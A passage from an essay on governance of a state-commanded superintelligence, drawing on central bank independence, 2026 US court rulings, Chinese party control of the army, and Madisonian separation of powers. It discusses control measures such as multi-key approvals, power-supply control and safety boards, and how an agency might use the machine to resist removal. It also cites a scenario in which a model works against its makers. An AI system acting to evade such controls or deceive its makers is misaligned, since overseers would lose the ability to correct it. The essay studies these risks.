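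The Continental Congress printed so much money to fight the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless, and in 1780 George Washington warned of mutiny in the army. Congress responded by chartering a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a ruling on the Federal Reserve, the current US central bank, the Supreme Court described this as Congress tying its own hands.

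### Time inconsistency

Even a well-meaning government may need to limit its own future choices. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the kindest thing it can do is protect them. People know this, so they build. The promise was the best policy when the government made it, but no longer the best once the houses were there. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

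In 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation. Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap for employers and they hire more people. A government can therefore create jobs by surprising everyone with inflation. A simple version of the model gives the government this loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

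π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The π² term is the harm from inflation. The other term is the harm from having too few jobs, which is zero when inflation exceeds expectations by k percentage points. λ is the weight the government gives to jobs relative to prices. Let λ be 1 and k be 2.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, its loss is 0 + (−2)², or 4. But once wages are settled, allowing 1% inflation lowers the loss to 1 + (−1)², or 2, so the government breaks its promise.

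The workers can do this calculation too. If they expect 1% inflation, the government's best choice is 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, its best choice is 1.75%. Expected and actual inflation keep rising until both reach 2%, where the government no longer gains from a surprise. Its loss is then 2² + (−2)², or 8. The country has higher inflation than if the government had kept its promise, but no more jobs, because nobody is surprised.

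| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0%, keeping its promise | 4 |
| 0% | 1%, breaking its promise | 2 |
| 2% | 2%, as everyone expected | 8 |
| 2% | 0%, although nobody believed it would | 16 |

An honest government that nobody believes does worst of all, because wages rise by 2% while prices stay the same, and employers cut jobs. To avoid this, the government has to prove in advance that it can be trusted.

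In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this by giving the decision to a central banker who cares less about jobs than the public does. If the central banker's λ is a quarter, inflation settles at 0.5%. The public's loss, calculated with its own λ of 1, is then 4.25, almost as low as with a kept promise. But this works only if the government can't dismiss the central banker, because otherwise it would appoint someone more obliging before the next election.

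### The same problem with a superintelligence

A president might want the opposition to vote for a state superintelligence project and the AI companies to hand over their best models. To get their cooperation, he promises never to use the system for personal advantage, such as spying on rivals or helping his campaign. Once the project is running and nobody else has a comparable system, he no longer needs their cooperation, and breaking the promise could win him the next election. The opposition can foresee this, so it might refuse to fund the project or try to get control of the system first. The country could then lose the project's benefits because nobody could make a believable promise. The president would therefore also gain from a way to make his promise binding.

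The parallel also holds for an honest president. He might sincerely promise not to read his opponents' messages, then suspect that one opponent was working for a foreign power and decide that the public interest required him to read that person's messages.

The analogy with a central bank holds less well after a promise is broken. Workers and employers negotiate wages every year, so a government that breaks its promise of low inflation faces higher expectations the next time, and it may keep its word to protect its reputation. A president who had used a superintelligence to disable the opposition would not need anyone to believe him again. It is therefore more important to bind him beforehand, and the arrangement has to work the first time.

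The bigger difference is what the agency's head would gain. A central banker gains little personally from a burst of inflation, which is one reason to trust central bankers with interest rates. The head of an agency that commanded a superintelligence could use it for almost anything a president might want, including staying in office. Delegation would move the temptation from the president to the agency's head. The economist Bennett McCallum made a related argument in 1995, that central bank independence only relocates the time-inconsistency problem, since the government still has to keep its promise to leave the bank alone.

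### The evidence on independence and inflation

If the theory is right, countries with more independent central banks should have lower inflation. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 1955 to 1988. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Independence made little difference to growth or unemployment, which fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which inflation that everyone expects creates no jobs.

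Many governments then made their central banks more independent. In the St. Louis Fed's figures, no advanced economy had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, and 13 had one by 2003, mostly because they had joined the European Central Bank. Inflation fell in most of the world over the same period. But it also fell sharply in the United States, where the Federal Reserve had become no more independent by the same measure. Faster productivity growth and global competition also held prices down.

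Recent datasets are much larger. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) codes the central bank laws of 192 countries between 1970 and 2023, covering personnel, objectives, policymaking and limits on lending. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) uses a different index for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, a period with 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. It estimates that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top quarter would eventually lower annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and about 10.3 points in a developing country. The effect takes time, probably because people wait to see whether a government respects the new law before changing their expectations.

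This evidence doesn't prove that independence causes low inflation. Governments often reform their central banks after a bout of high inflation, when inflation might have fallen anyway. A public that hates inflation may also elect governments that both control it and support an independent bank, in which case the bank's independence would be partly a result of public opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises this objection, that the studies may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation. Athanasopoulos and colleagues try to address the problem with a statistical method that isolates reforms that a country's own inflation did not cause, and they still find the effect. However, they describe the wider evidence as conflicting.

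A central bank's legal independence also matters less than it appears to. In 1992 Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti pointed out that a bank's actual independence also depends on informal arrangements with the government, the quality of its research department and its leaders' personalities. Athanasopoulos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Drechsel which found that personal contact between American presidents and the Federal Reserve's chair can raise inflation strongly and persistently. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, published by SUERF, a European research network on money and finance, found that reforms work best in democracies where central banks have to account publicly for their decisions.

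A state that copied a central bank's statute for an agency commanding a superintelligence might give that agency much less independence in practice than the law provides on paper. The agency would need a free press and an attentive legislature to protect its independence. A president who couldn't dismiss the agency's head could still influence him informally, for example at weekly dinners.

### Tucker's conditions

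Central bankers are unelected, so their independence needs a democratic justification even if it works. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to provide one in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that a legislature should give power to an independent agency only under certain conditions. An agency in command of a superintelligence would meet some of them.

A legislature can give a central bank a clear goal, such as keeping inflation at 2%, and check whether the bank meets it. An agency told to use a superintelligence "in the public interest" would have to decide for itself what the public interest was. A narrower goal, such as preventing any use of the superintelligence against a citizen without a court's approval, might be clear enough.

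The public's preferences are stable on some serious matters. People have disliked high inflation for generations, and presumably would always dislike a coup. But they disagree about whether to spend a superintelligence's time on medicine, defence or cheaper housing, and they change their minds between elections.

The strongest argument for giving command to an independent agency is that politicians have trouble making credible commitments. They would be far more tempted to misuse a superintelligence than to print money.

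**Central banks have tools that work, and outside experts can judge how they use them.** They have decades of experience with interest rates, and thousands of economists criticise their decisions. An agency commanding a superintelligence would have no such experience to draw on, because nobody has ever commanded one. If the project were secret, most of the people qualified to criticise it would also work for it.

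**The agency must not make big choices about values, the distribution of wealth or political power.** Central banks already strain this condition, since low interest rates raise house prices, which favours homeowners. An agency with full command of a superintelligence would break it routinely. Deciding which disease to cure first is a choice about values, and automating an industry moves wealth from its workers to its owners.

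The legislature can oversee the agency and the whole arrangement, but Congress only partly succeeded in overseeing the Atomic Energy Commission, whose technology was far simpler than superintelligence.

**Society can reward the officials with esteem.** Tucker hopes that officials will stick to their purpose because they care about their reputation. This could also work for officials who command a superintelligence, and the job would surely carry prestige. But concern for his reputation would restrain an official less if he could use the superintelligence to influence what people thought of him.

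Giving the agency full command fails Tucker's conditions on the goal and, more seriously, on values and power. A legislature could come closer to meeting them by giving the agency a smaller job. Ministers would decide what the machine should do, and the agency would check their orders against a short list of prohibitions before passing them on. It would refuse orders to help with an election campaign, for example, or to search private records without a warrant. Ministers would make the choices about medicine and housing, and the agency would decide only whether an order was prohibited, which ministers are worst placed to judge.

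Tucker also wants the law to state in advance what happens in a crisis, when an agency reaches the limits of its powers and politicians have to decide whether to extend them. Central banks reach those limits perhaps once in a decade or two. An agency commanding a superintelligence could reach them every week, because the superintelligence could find possibilities that the law had not anticipated.

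### Where the comparison with a central bank fails

Even the smaller job would be harder to supervise than a central bank's. In October 2022 British inflation reached 11.1%, more than nine points above the Bank of England's target, and everyone who bought groceries could see that the Bank had missed it. No monthly statistic would show that the agency had approved an improper order. An agency that did its job badly in secret might look the same to the public as one that did it well.

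A central bank also has few tools. It can change interest rates, buy bonds and lend to banks. A governor who wanted to take over the country would have no police, and soldiers wouldn't obey him. But the agency's superintelligence could do the work of police, analysts and propagandists, so the official who was supposed to refuse the president's improper orders could give it improper orders himself.

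The most important safeguard on central banks is that a legislature can overrule them, but the Second Bank of the United States shows that a bank can resist elected officials. Congress chartered it in 1816, with private shareholders choosing 20 of its 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter in 1832 and began moving the government's deposits to other banks the next year. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, called in loans and restricted credit, partly in the hope that the resulting distress would make Congress save the bank. Businesses failed, but the public blamed Biddle, and the federal charter expired in 1836.

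Biddle had only one means of pressure, and it wasn't strong enough. An agency with a superintelligence would have much better ones. It could find out which legislators planned to vote against it and what would change their minds. It could also keep running the machine after it was legally required to stop. Central bank independence is safe because the bank is weaker than the state that created it, but an agency in command of a superintelligence might not be. Giving the agency's head a long term and protection from dismissal would also make a bad appointment harder to undo.

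Another body could control the machine's electricity supply, and several board members could be required to approve each sensitive order. These partial remedies would help while the machine was obedient and the board was divided, but they would do little against a united board that had already used the machine to prepare for a confrontation.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Even if the United States Congress accepted these risks, it probably could not create the agency because of the two Supreme Court rulings of 29 June 2026.

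In March 2025 President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not cite any of the failings for which the statute allowed dismissal. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had protected the commissioners because it saw their work as mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that courts at first applied that case broadly, protecting members of other boards too.

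The Supreme Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, the precedent that had protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Under unitary executive theory, the president can dismiss anyone who uses that power. The commission clearly used it, since it wrote binding rules, decided cases against businesses and sued them, and in September 2025 it had won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts also doubted that such agencies were ever free of politics, because officials whom the president can't control tend to become more dependent on Congress.

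Roberts still allowed Congress to create independent bodies to help with its own functions, for instance by investigating and reporting. The Court did not rule on specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or on functions that officials outside the executive branch have traditionally performed. The law firm summary *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) infers that judges may treat agencies with more limited functions differently.

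### *Trump v. Cook*

The Federal Reserve's case began in August 2025, when Trump tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only "for cause".

The Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. Its immediate reason was the narrow one that Trump had not given her a proper account of the evidence or a chance to answer it. A social media post saying that she "must resign, now!!!" did not meet that requirement. The Court added that "cause" has to be substantial and can't be an excuse to find a more congenial governor, but did not define it further. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted that Trump could therefore try again.

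The majority also said that protecting the governors is constitutional. It argued that the founders had seen what happened when people even suspected politicians of manipulating money, so they kept the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, out of the president's control. The Second Bank followed the same principle, and the majority placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition.

Two of the four dissenters criticised this argument. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the early banks neither held governmental power nor regulated other banks, while the Federal Reserve's board does both. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions and asked whether history might justify other exceptions. The majority did not answer her. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions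 Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says it is still unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have this protection.

### Whether Congress could create the agency

Suppose Congress created a board of seven members with 14-year terms to command a superintelligence, and the president fired its chair for refusing an order. If the machine inspected companies, froze accounts or enforced safety rules, the board would be executing the law against private parties, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* would let the president dismiss its members. If the machine defended the country, the president could also invoke his authority as commander-in-chief. The board might ask for an exception like the Federal Reserve's, but it would have no historical predecessor like the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791.

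Congress couldn't easily avoid the problem by giving the superintelligence to the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers only weakly connected to monetary policy.

Creating an independent agency whose independence is later struck down could be worse than never creating it. When the Court finds that officials have unlawful protection from dismissal, it usually strikes out the protection and leaves the rest of the statute in force. The president would then have full control of an agency to which Congress had given enormous powers because it expected him not to control it. Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether Congress would have created some existing agencies without that expectation. Congress could protect itself by writing into the statute that the board's authority over the superintelligence ends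 if its members lose their protection, though a court would ultimately decide whether that clause was valid.

Congress could more safely create an independent body to inspect the machine, read the log of its orders and report what it found. Such a body would be useful, but it wouldn't command the machine. Another option is to amend the constitution, which requires approval by two-thirds of each chamber and three-quarters of the states.

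### A British agency

The United Kingdom could create such an agency with an ordinary law. Parliament can pass or repeal any statute by a simple majority, and British courts can't strike one down for giving an agency too much power. The Bank of England Act 1998 would be an obvious model. The government sets the inflation target each year, and the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. For a superintelligence, Parliament could write the standing instructions and the agency could give the operational orders. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. The agency could have to publish a similar letter whenever the superintelligence did something its instructions didn't cover.

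The 1998 law also lets the Treasury take over interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. Its order expires after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. This limit suits interest rates, which take a year or more to affect prices. But a prime minister who took command of a superintelligence might be able to use it within 28 days to stay in command without Parliament's approval.

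Parliament could abolish the agency as easily as it could create it. A prime minister with a loyal majority could pass the necessary law within days, so the agency would protect the public from him only while his own party was willing to defend it. This is McCallum's objection in practice. The European Central Bank has a stronger guarantee because its independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if all 27 member governments agree. An agency with that guarantee could resist any single prime minister, but if its own leaders misused the machine, no one could lawfully remove their treaty protection without the same unanimous agreement.

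## Command by a ruling party, as in China

China's Communist Party directs the president, the legislature and the government agencies, so the country's leaders would not have to choose which of them should command a superintelligence. The party also commands the armed forces, and how it does so is the best available guide to how it would command a superintelligence. This model has advantages, but it also shows how command can pass from an organisation of about 100 million members to one man.

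### An army that belongs to the party

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the party. He wanted the party to control its soldiers and to stop them from choosing its leader. The party founded the People's Liberation Army in 1927, and the army's victory in the civil war let the party found the People's Republic in 1949. Under Article 29 of the constitution the armed forces "belong to the people", but The Strategist's *How China commands its ‘people’s army’* describes the army as a branch of the party and not of the state.

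After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, Premier Wen Jiabao, the head of the government, tried to send troops to help with the rescue. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military*, they did not move until the next day, when the Central Military Commission ordered them to. The defence ministry couldn't have sent them either, since it deals mainly with foreign countries.

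The Central Military Commission, a small committee, commands China's armed forces. Officially there are two commissions with the same members, one belonging to the party and one to the state. The party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials, forms the party commission, and the legislature elects the state commission four to six months later. Holly Snape, a lecturer in politics at the University of Glasgow, points out that this delay once left a dangerous doubt about whom the army should obey if the two commissions had different chairmen during a crisis. In *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, she explains that the party settled the matter in 2017 by writing its own chairman's authority into its charter.

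The party also has an organisation inside the army. A large unit has both a commander and a political commissar, who share responsibility for it. The commissar looks after loyalty, discipline and personnel. Major decisions go to a party committee that includes both, although in an emergency the commander can act first and report afterwards. A commander planning a coup would have to win over or deceive the commissar.

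Commissars have not always kept the army under control. By the time Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, corruption was widespread among officers, and neither ideology nor the existing supervision had stopped it (NDU Press 2019). Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had limited authority over his own generals. For his first two years as party leader he was not chairman of the commission, because the previous leader, Jiang Zemin, had kept the post.

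### The chairman responsibility system

To remedy this, Xi strengthened the "chairman responsibility system", the rule that the commission's chairman is responsible for all its work and decides all major questions of defence. The rule has been in the state constitution since 1982, but under Hu the vice-chairmen, who were generals, ran much of the army. Snape has pieced together from party and military documents how Xi put the rule into practice.

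The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, military budgets and major weapons programmes, and must sign every official document the commission issues. He also approves the agenda of its main meetings. A vice-chairman needs his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops. Lower units have to request instructions on important matters and then report how they carried them out, and inspectors check that the reports are true. Xi also abolished the four general departments, whose powerful chiefs had stood between the chairman and the troops.

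The full texts of many of these rules are secret, and outsiders cannot tell how well they work. But the rules show that when Chinese officials speak of the party's "absolute leadership" over the army, they mean leadership through one person.

### Party bodies for AI

The party has run a secret weapons programme before. In 1962 it set up a special commission to oversee the development of nuclear weapons, and China tested its first bomb two years later. In 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes as a return to that approach. The commission sets national strategy, chooses major research projects and coordinates the national laboratories. The science ministry is its permanent office. The commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's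 seven top leaders, who served as Xi's chief of staff for ten years. Separate groups oversee military technology and technology with both military and civilian uses.

Cheung infers that Xi has the final say, because the commission must report either to him or to bodies he leads. This is very likely right, but the commission has not named most of its members, and its published duties concern research, not command of a finished system.

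Analysts also disagree about how much China's leaders want a superintelligence. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence has become a top priority. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's leading committee of about two dozen people, to seize the advantage in AI and build "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software. A government plan that August set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Other analysts think China mainly wants to spread useful AI through its economy. Johnson relies partly on reading broad phrases such as "new generation AI" as references to general intelligence, which Xi did not name in his main speech on AI in 2018.

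China's most capable models come from companies, so the party's influence over companies matters too. The party's charter calls for a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members on staff, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. In a private firm, this organisation has no formal right to run the business, but officials have other means of influence. Harris and Harris cite reports that the provincial party committee screened prospective investors in DeepSeek, a leading AI company, and that some employees had to hand in their passports. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes the party's control of information as embedded in Chinese models, so the party already influences some of their standing instructions.

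Chinese companies can also influence the state. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that the system is not purely top-down. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* reports similar research by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, who found that companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help to shape the safeguards on their own models. These findings describe ordinary peacetime regulation. They do not show that a company could refuse if the party demanded its best model, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. Chinese courts would probably not side with the company, but that is also an inference, since no such demand has become public.

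### Extending the army's rules to a machine

If the party applied its military rules to a superintelligence, the chairman of the Central Military Commission would approve every major order. The data centre would have a party committee, and a commissar would supervise the operators. The machine would have standing instructions to obey the party's chairman if he and the state's chairman disagreed.

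The rule about major orders would soon cause trouble, because a chairman couldn't personally approve thousands of operations a day. Snape notes that too many requests for instructions can already create backlogs. The chairman would have to classify most operations as minor and let the machine or its operators decide.

The commissars would have much less to do. The party put them in the army because soldiers might disobey, or might obey an ambitious general. With an obedient machine, they would only have to watch the few people who gave it orders, and the chairman could have the machine do that instead. The party committees give the party, as distinct from its leader, a presence in the army, but with a superintelligence they would be the easiest part of the system to remove.

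### The case for party command

Xi told China's leading scientists in 2016 that the country's greatest advantage was its ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things". A defender of party command would argue that this ability would help China build a superintelligence, which needs chips, electricity, data and talent. The party can direct ministries, provinces, banks and companies to supply them, and it can keep to a plan for decades. Cheung describes science goals that run to 2035 and manufacturing goals that run to the mid-2040s. Cheung also cites a Chinese review which found that the number of critical technologies under foreign control had fallen from 35 to 14 in five years.

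Defenders would also say that elections make a superintelligence more dangerous. An American president might use one to beat the opposition, or lose office and hand it to someone who had promised to reverse every rule on its use. The Communist Party, they would argue, has no electoral rival to use it against and no change of government to plan for. Party discipline covers every state body, so the same inspectors could investigate a general, a minister or a company director. *Communist Party Controls the Gun in China* (2017) reports that the army's newspaper has credited the chairman responsibility system with "achieving a long period of peace and stability" for party and state.

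The argument about resources is strong. Unity also helps, because a divided government might give a superintelligence contradictory orders. But a united government can make an enormous mistake before anyone stops it. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a crash programme of collective farming and industry, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Officials who knew the harvest figures were false were afraid to say so.

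The claim about elections is weaker. The party has no opposition to spy on because it doesn't permit one, but its leaders compete for power among themselves. Party discipline restrains everyone below the top leader, but the inspectors who enforce it ultimately report to him. The case for party command is therefore strongest if the party's leaders actually govern together.

### Testing the claim that the machine would be Xi's

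Harris and Harris expect Xi to control any superintelligence the party commands, because they think the party's institutions do not constrain him. The purge of China's generals is the best recent test of that claim.

On 24 January 2026 the army's newspaper accused two members of the Central Military Commission, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, of "seriously trampling on" the chairman responsibility system. Zhang, the senior vice-chairman and a Politburo member, was a close ally of Xi, and their fathers had served together in the civil war. Liu was the chief of the joint staff. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed both from the state Central Military Commission, which had begun with seven members and now had two active ones, including Xi (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion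 from the party and the army (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) cites an American research institute's estimate that more than 100 senior commanders had probably been purged since 2022.

These events support Harris and Harris on the main point. A committee that has lost five of its seven members can hardly restrain its chairman. If Zhang's rank and family ties couldn't protect him, other officials have little reason to feel safe. The Politburo and the legislature gave their formal approval months after the generals had fallen. Outsiders don't know whether any member objected, because the meetings are secret.

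The purges may also show limits to Xi's power. He had promoted many of these officers himself, and if the charges are true, they were defying or deceiving him more than a decade after he took power. The charges may also be a pretext, and Snape cautions that the official account doesn't reveal why Zhang and Liu fell. Either way, it was easier for Xi to remove a general than to be sure one was loyal.

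The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the purges strengthened Xi's control but left important posts vacant and raised doubts about whether the army was ready to fight. Zhang and Liu, both purged, were among the few serving generals who had seen combat. Snape thinks the loss may matter less than it seems, because Xi's reforms had already moved expertise and authority to the regional commands. But those commands also rely on people, and as long as Xi needs capable officers, each purge does him some harm. An obedient superintelligence could remove much of that harm.

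### Why dictators share power

The political scientist Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that, of 303 dictators who fell by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings only 32. Few dictators can govern alone, so they promise their allies money, posts and influence in return for support. No court can enforce these promises, because a court with that power would itself be a check on the dictator, so his allies can only threaten to replace him.

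Committees such as a politburo make the bargain between a ruler and his allies more stable. Regular meetings let the allies see what the ruler is doing, so they are less likely to revolt over a false suspicion, and he is less likely to cheat them unnoticed. But these committees' rules bind him only while the threat of revolt is believable. Svolik uses this to explain why collective leadership restrained Jiang and Hu but not Mao or Deng Xiaoping, who had far more personal authority than their colleagues. Later events fit the theory. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022.

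Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, express the threat in a formula. Suppose that governing requires a share κ of all the power in a country, and that the ruler personally holds a share λ. He recruits just enough allies to make up the difference, κ − λ. A challenger can count on everyone outside the ruling group, who together hold 1 − κ, and so needs a further 2κ − 1 from the ruler's allies. The fraction of allies who must desert is:

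(2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

If governing takes 60% of the power, the formula gives these results:

| Ruler's own share | Share his allies supply | Fraction of allies who must desert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% |

Once the ruler's own share exceeds 40%, his allies can't replace him even if all of them desert, because they and everyone else together hold less than the 60% needed to govern. He still needs them to govern until his share reaches 60%.

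An obedient superintelligence would add to the ruler's share of power. If he held 20% and the machine added a third as much power as already existed in the country, his share would rise to 40%, and one loyal ally would be enough to keep him in office. If it added as much as already existed, his share would be 60% and he could govern without allies. Nobody can measure power this precisely, but the order of events doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The allies would lose the ability to remove their leader while he still needed their help, so they might not notice in time.

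### A politburo its leader no longer needs

The Soviet Politburo went through a similar change without a superintelligence. Until the mid-1930s its members debated and decided the main questions together. Then Stalin's purges gave him enough power to rule alone. The formal rules hardly changed, but Boix and Svolik describe how he made the important decisions with four to eight men. He chose the men, the place and the agenda, and they often met late at night and without records.

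The committee recovered when Stalin weakened. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year, with regular procedures and a fixed membership. After he died in 1953 they restored collective leadership, and in 1964 insiders removed his successor, Nikita Khrushchev. A superintelligence would make such a recovery less likely, since it could keep doing the government's work while its commander was ill. It might also keep him healthy for longer. His death would still raise the question of whom the machine should obey next.

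A member of China's Politburo would have good reason to fear the project. Today he may run a province, the police or a ministry, and the leader needs him to run it well. Once a machine could do his job, he would keep his title only as long as the leader liked him. Harris and Harris expect that power struggles or even coup attempts could follow as senior officials realise this, and they think America might exploit them. But if America openly encouraged them, that could help Xi by letting him treat any doubts about the project as treason.

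Resistance would be hard to organise in any case. The members would have to act before the machine worked, while the danger was still hypothetical, and whoever spoke first would take the greatest risk. Snape notes that under the chairman responsibility system, even questioning a military reform could count as disloyalty. Some members would hope to be among the favoured few. Others might support the project because they feared an American superintelligence more than a Chinese one, just as many Americans support theirs out of fear of China's.

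They might do better to ask for a share in command. The machine could be built to refuse any major order unless, say, four of the party's seven top leaders had entered their own codes. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a ruler truly shares power only if he would lose something by breaking the arrangement. The codes would meet that test only if he couldn't order the engineers to remove them.

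Trust could help as well. Meng and Paine find in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last, because their leaders had to rely on their commanders during the fighting and continued to share power with them afterwards. The Chinese Communist Party came to power through rebellion, but the generation that fought the civil war is gone.

So the members' best protection would be to have people they trust among those who train the machine. They would have to arrange this early, but Xi's former chief of staff already heads the commission that chooses China's major research projects.

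## Command divided among the branches

A democracy can divide command among institutions whose leaders win office in different ways and often want different things, whereas a Politburo that required four codes for every major order would divide it among members of one party. Supporters of dividing command among the branches think the objections to each possible sole commander outweigh the arguments for it, so they conclude that no branch should hold all the powers that make up command.

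### Madison on means and motives

James Madison made the classic argument for dividing power in two newspaper essays of early 1788 supporting the proposed American constitution. In *The Federalist 47* he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", even if voters had elected the people holding it. Critics complained that the constitution mixed the branches, for instance by letting the president veto laws. Madison replied that the danger comes when one branch holds the whole power of another. He argued that a partial share in another branch's work is harmless and gives each branch a way to resist the others.

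Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* that written boundaries between the branches are too weak, and that the people in each branch also need "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the other branches. A senator who wants to be important will defend the Senate's powers, so the system can work even if senators are selfish.

With a superintelligence, people would still hold the offices and have motives to resist the other branches, but they might lose the means. Congress resists presidents mainly through laws and budgets, which work because officials and soldiers respect the law and need to be paid. Harris and Harris write that the Founders' mechanisms have held up over time but "weren't built to handle the extreme power" of such a technology. Each branch would need a way to restrain the machine directly, such as a key it can't run without.

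Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch of a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers. If a government had a superintelligence, the executive would probably be the strongest branch. Madison's reasoning would then favour splitting executive command, but Hamilton thought a divided executive would make a government slow and hard to hold responsible.

### Ways to divide a state project

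The simplest division would be inside the project. Harris and Harris would require several leaders, each responsible for a different concern such as strategy, security or control of the AI, to approve any training run likely to produce dangerous new capabilities before it began. The head of strategy would worry about falling behind China, and the head of control about losing control of the AI, so each would have a reason to resist the others. A former senior intelligence executive suggested adding an ombudsman for AI control, reporting directly to the project's leaders. But the same president could dismiss all of these people, and their approval would cover only how the project built the AI, not how anyone later used it.

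Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that Congress move decisions about technical safety from the project's leaders to a new board of civilian experts with binding authority. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, the new one could forbid a training run. Engineers would have to persuade a supermajority of its members that a model was safe before training it, using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems.

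Stopping would be much easier than starting. The president or any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. Separate teams would audit the project's safety work and estimate the risk of catastrophe, so the people who wanted to proceed wouldn't be the ones measuring the danger.

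Hastings-Woodhouse keeps the board out of strategic decisions, partly to limit its power, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power to others. The board could stop an unsafe machine but would have no power to block a president's bad order to a safe one.

Forethought deals with that problem more directly. Its main rule for the armed forces is that nobody should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to ensure this is to put each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can use a large force only through human subordinates. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together only on orders that several senior people have approved and a court could veto. The armed forces would also buy from several suppliers, which would have to design their weapons with AI from different projects so that one corrupt project could not subvert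 all the weapons.

For a single national project, Forethought adds four requirements:

- The government should centralise as little as possible, and prefer partnerships with companies to nationalisation.
- Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project.
- Formal rules should forbid using the AI for the political gain of a person or party, and should require the project to share its best capabilities.
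- No official inside the project should be able to make too many decisions alone.

Sharing capabilities matters most for Madison's purposes. A machine better than any human at strategy would help anyone who could consult it, even someone who commanded no weapons. Forethought recommends making such abilities public where possible, and otherwise giving legislators from several parties the same access as the head of state.

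### A committee in command

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines a committee that ends up commanding a superintelligence. In the scenario, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the best model of a fictional company, OpenBrain, may be working against its makers. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

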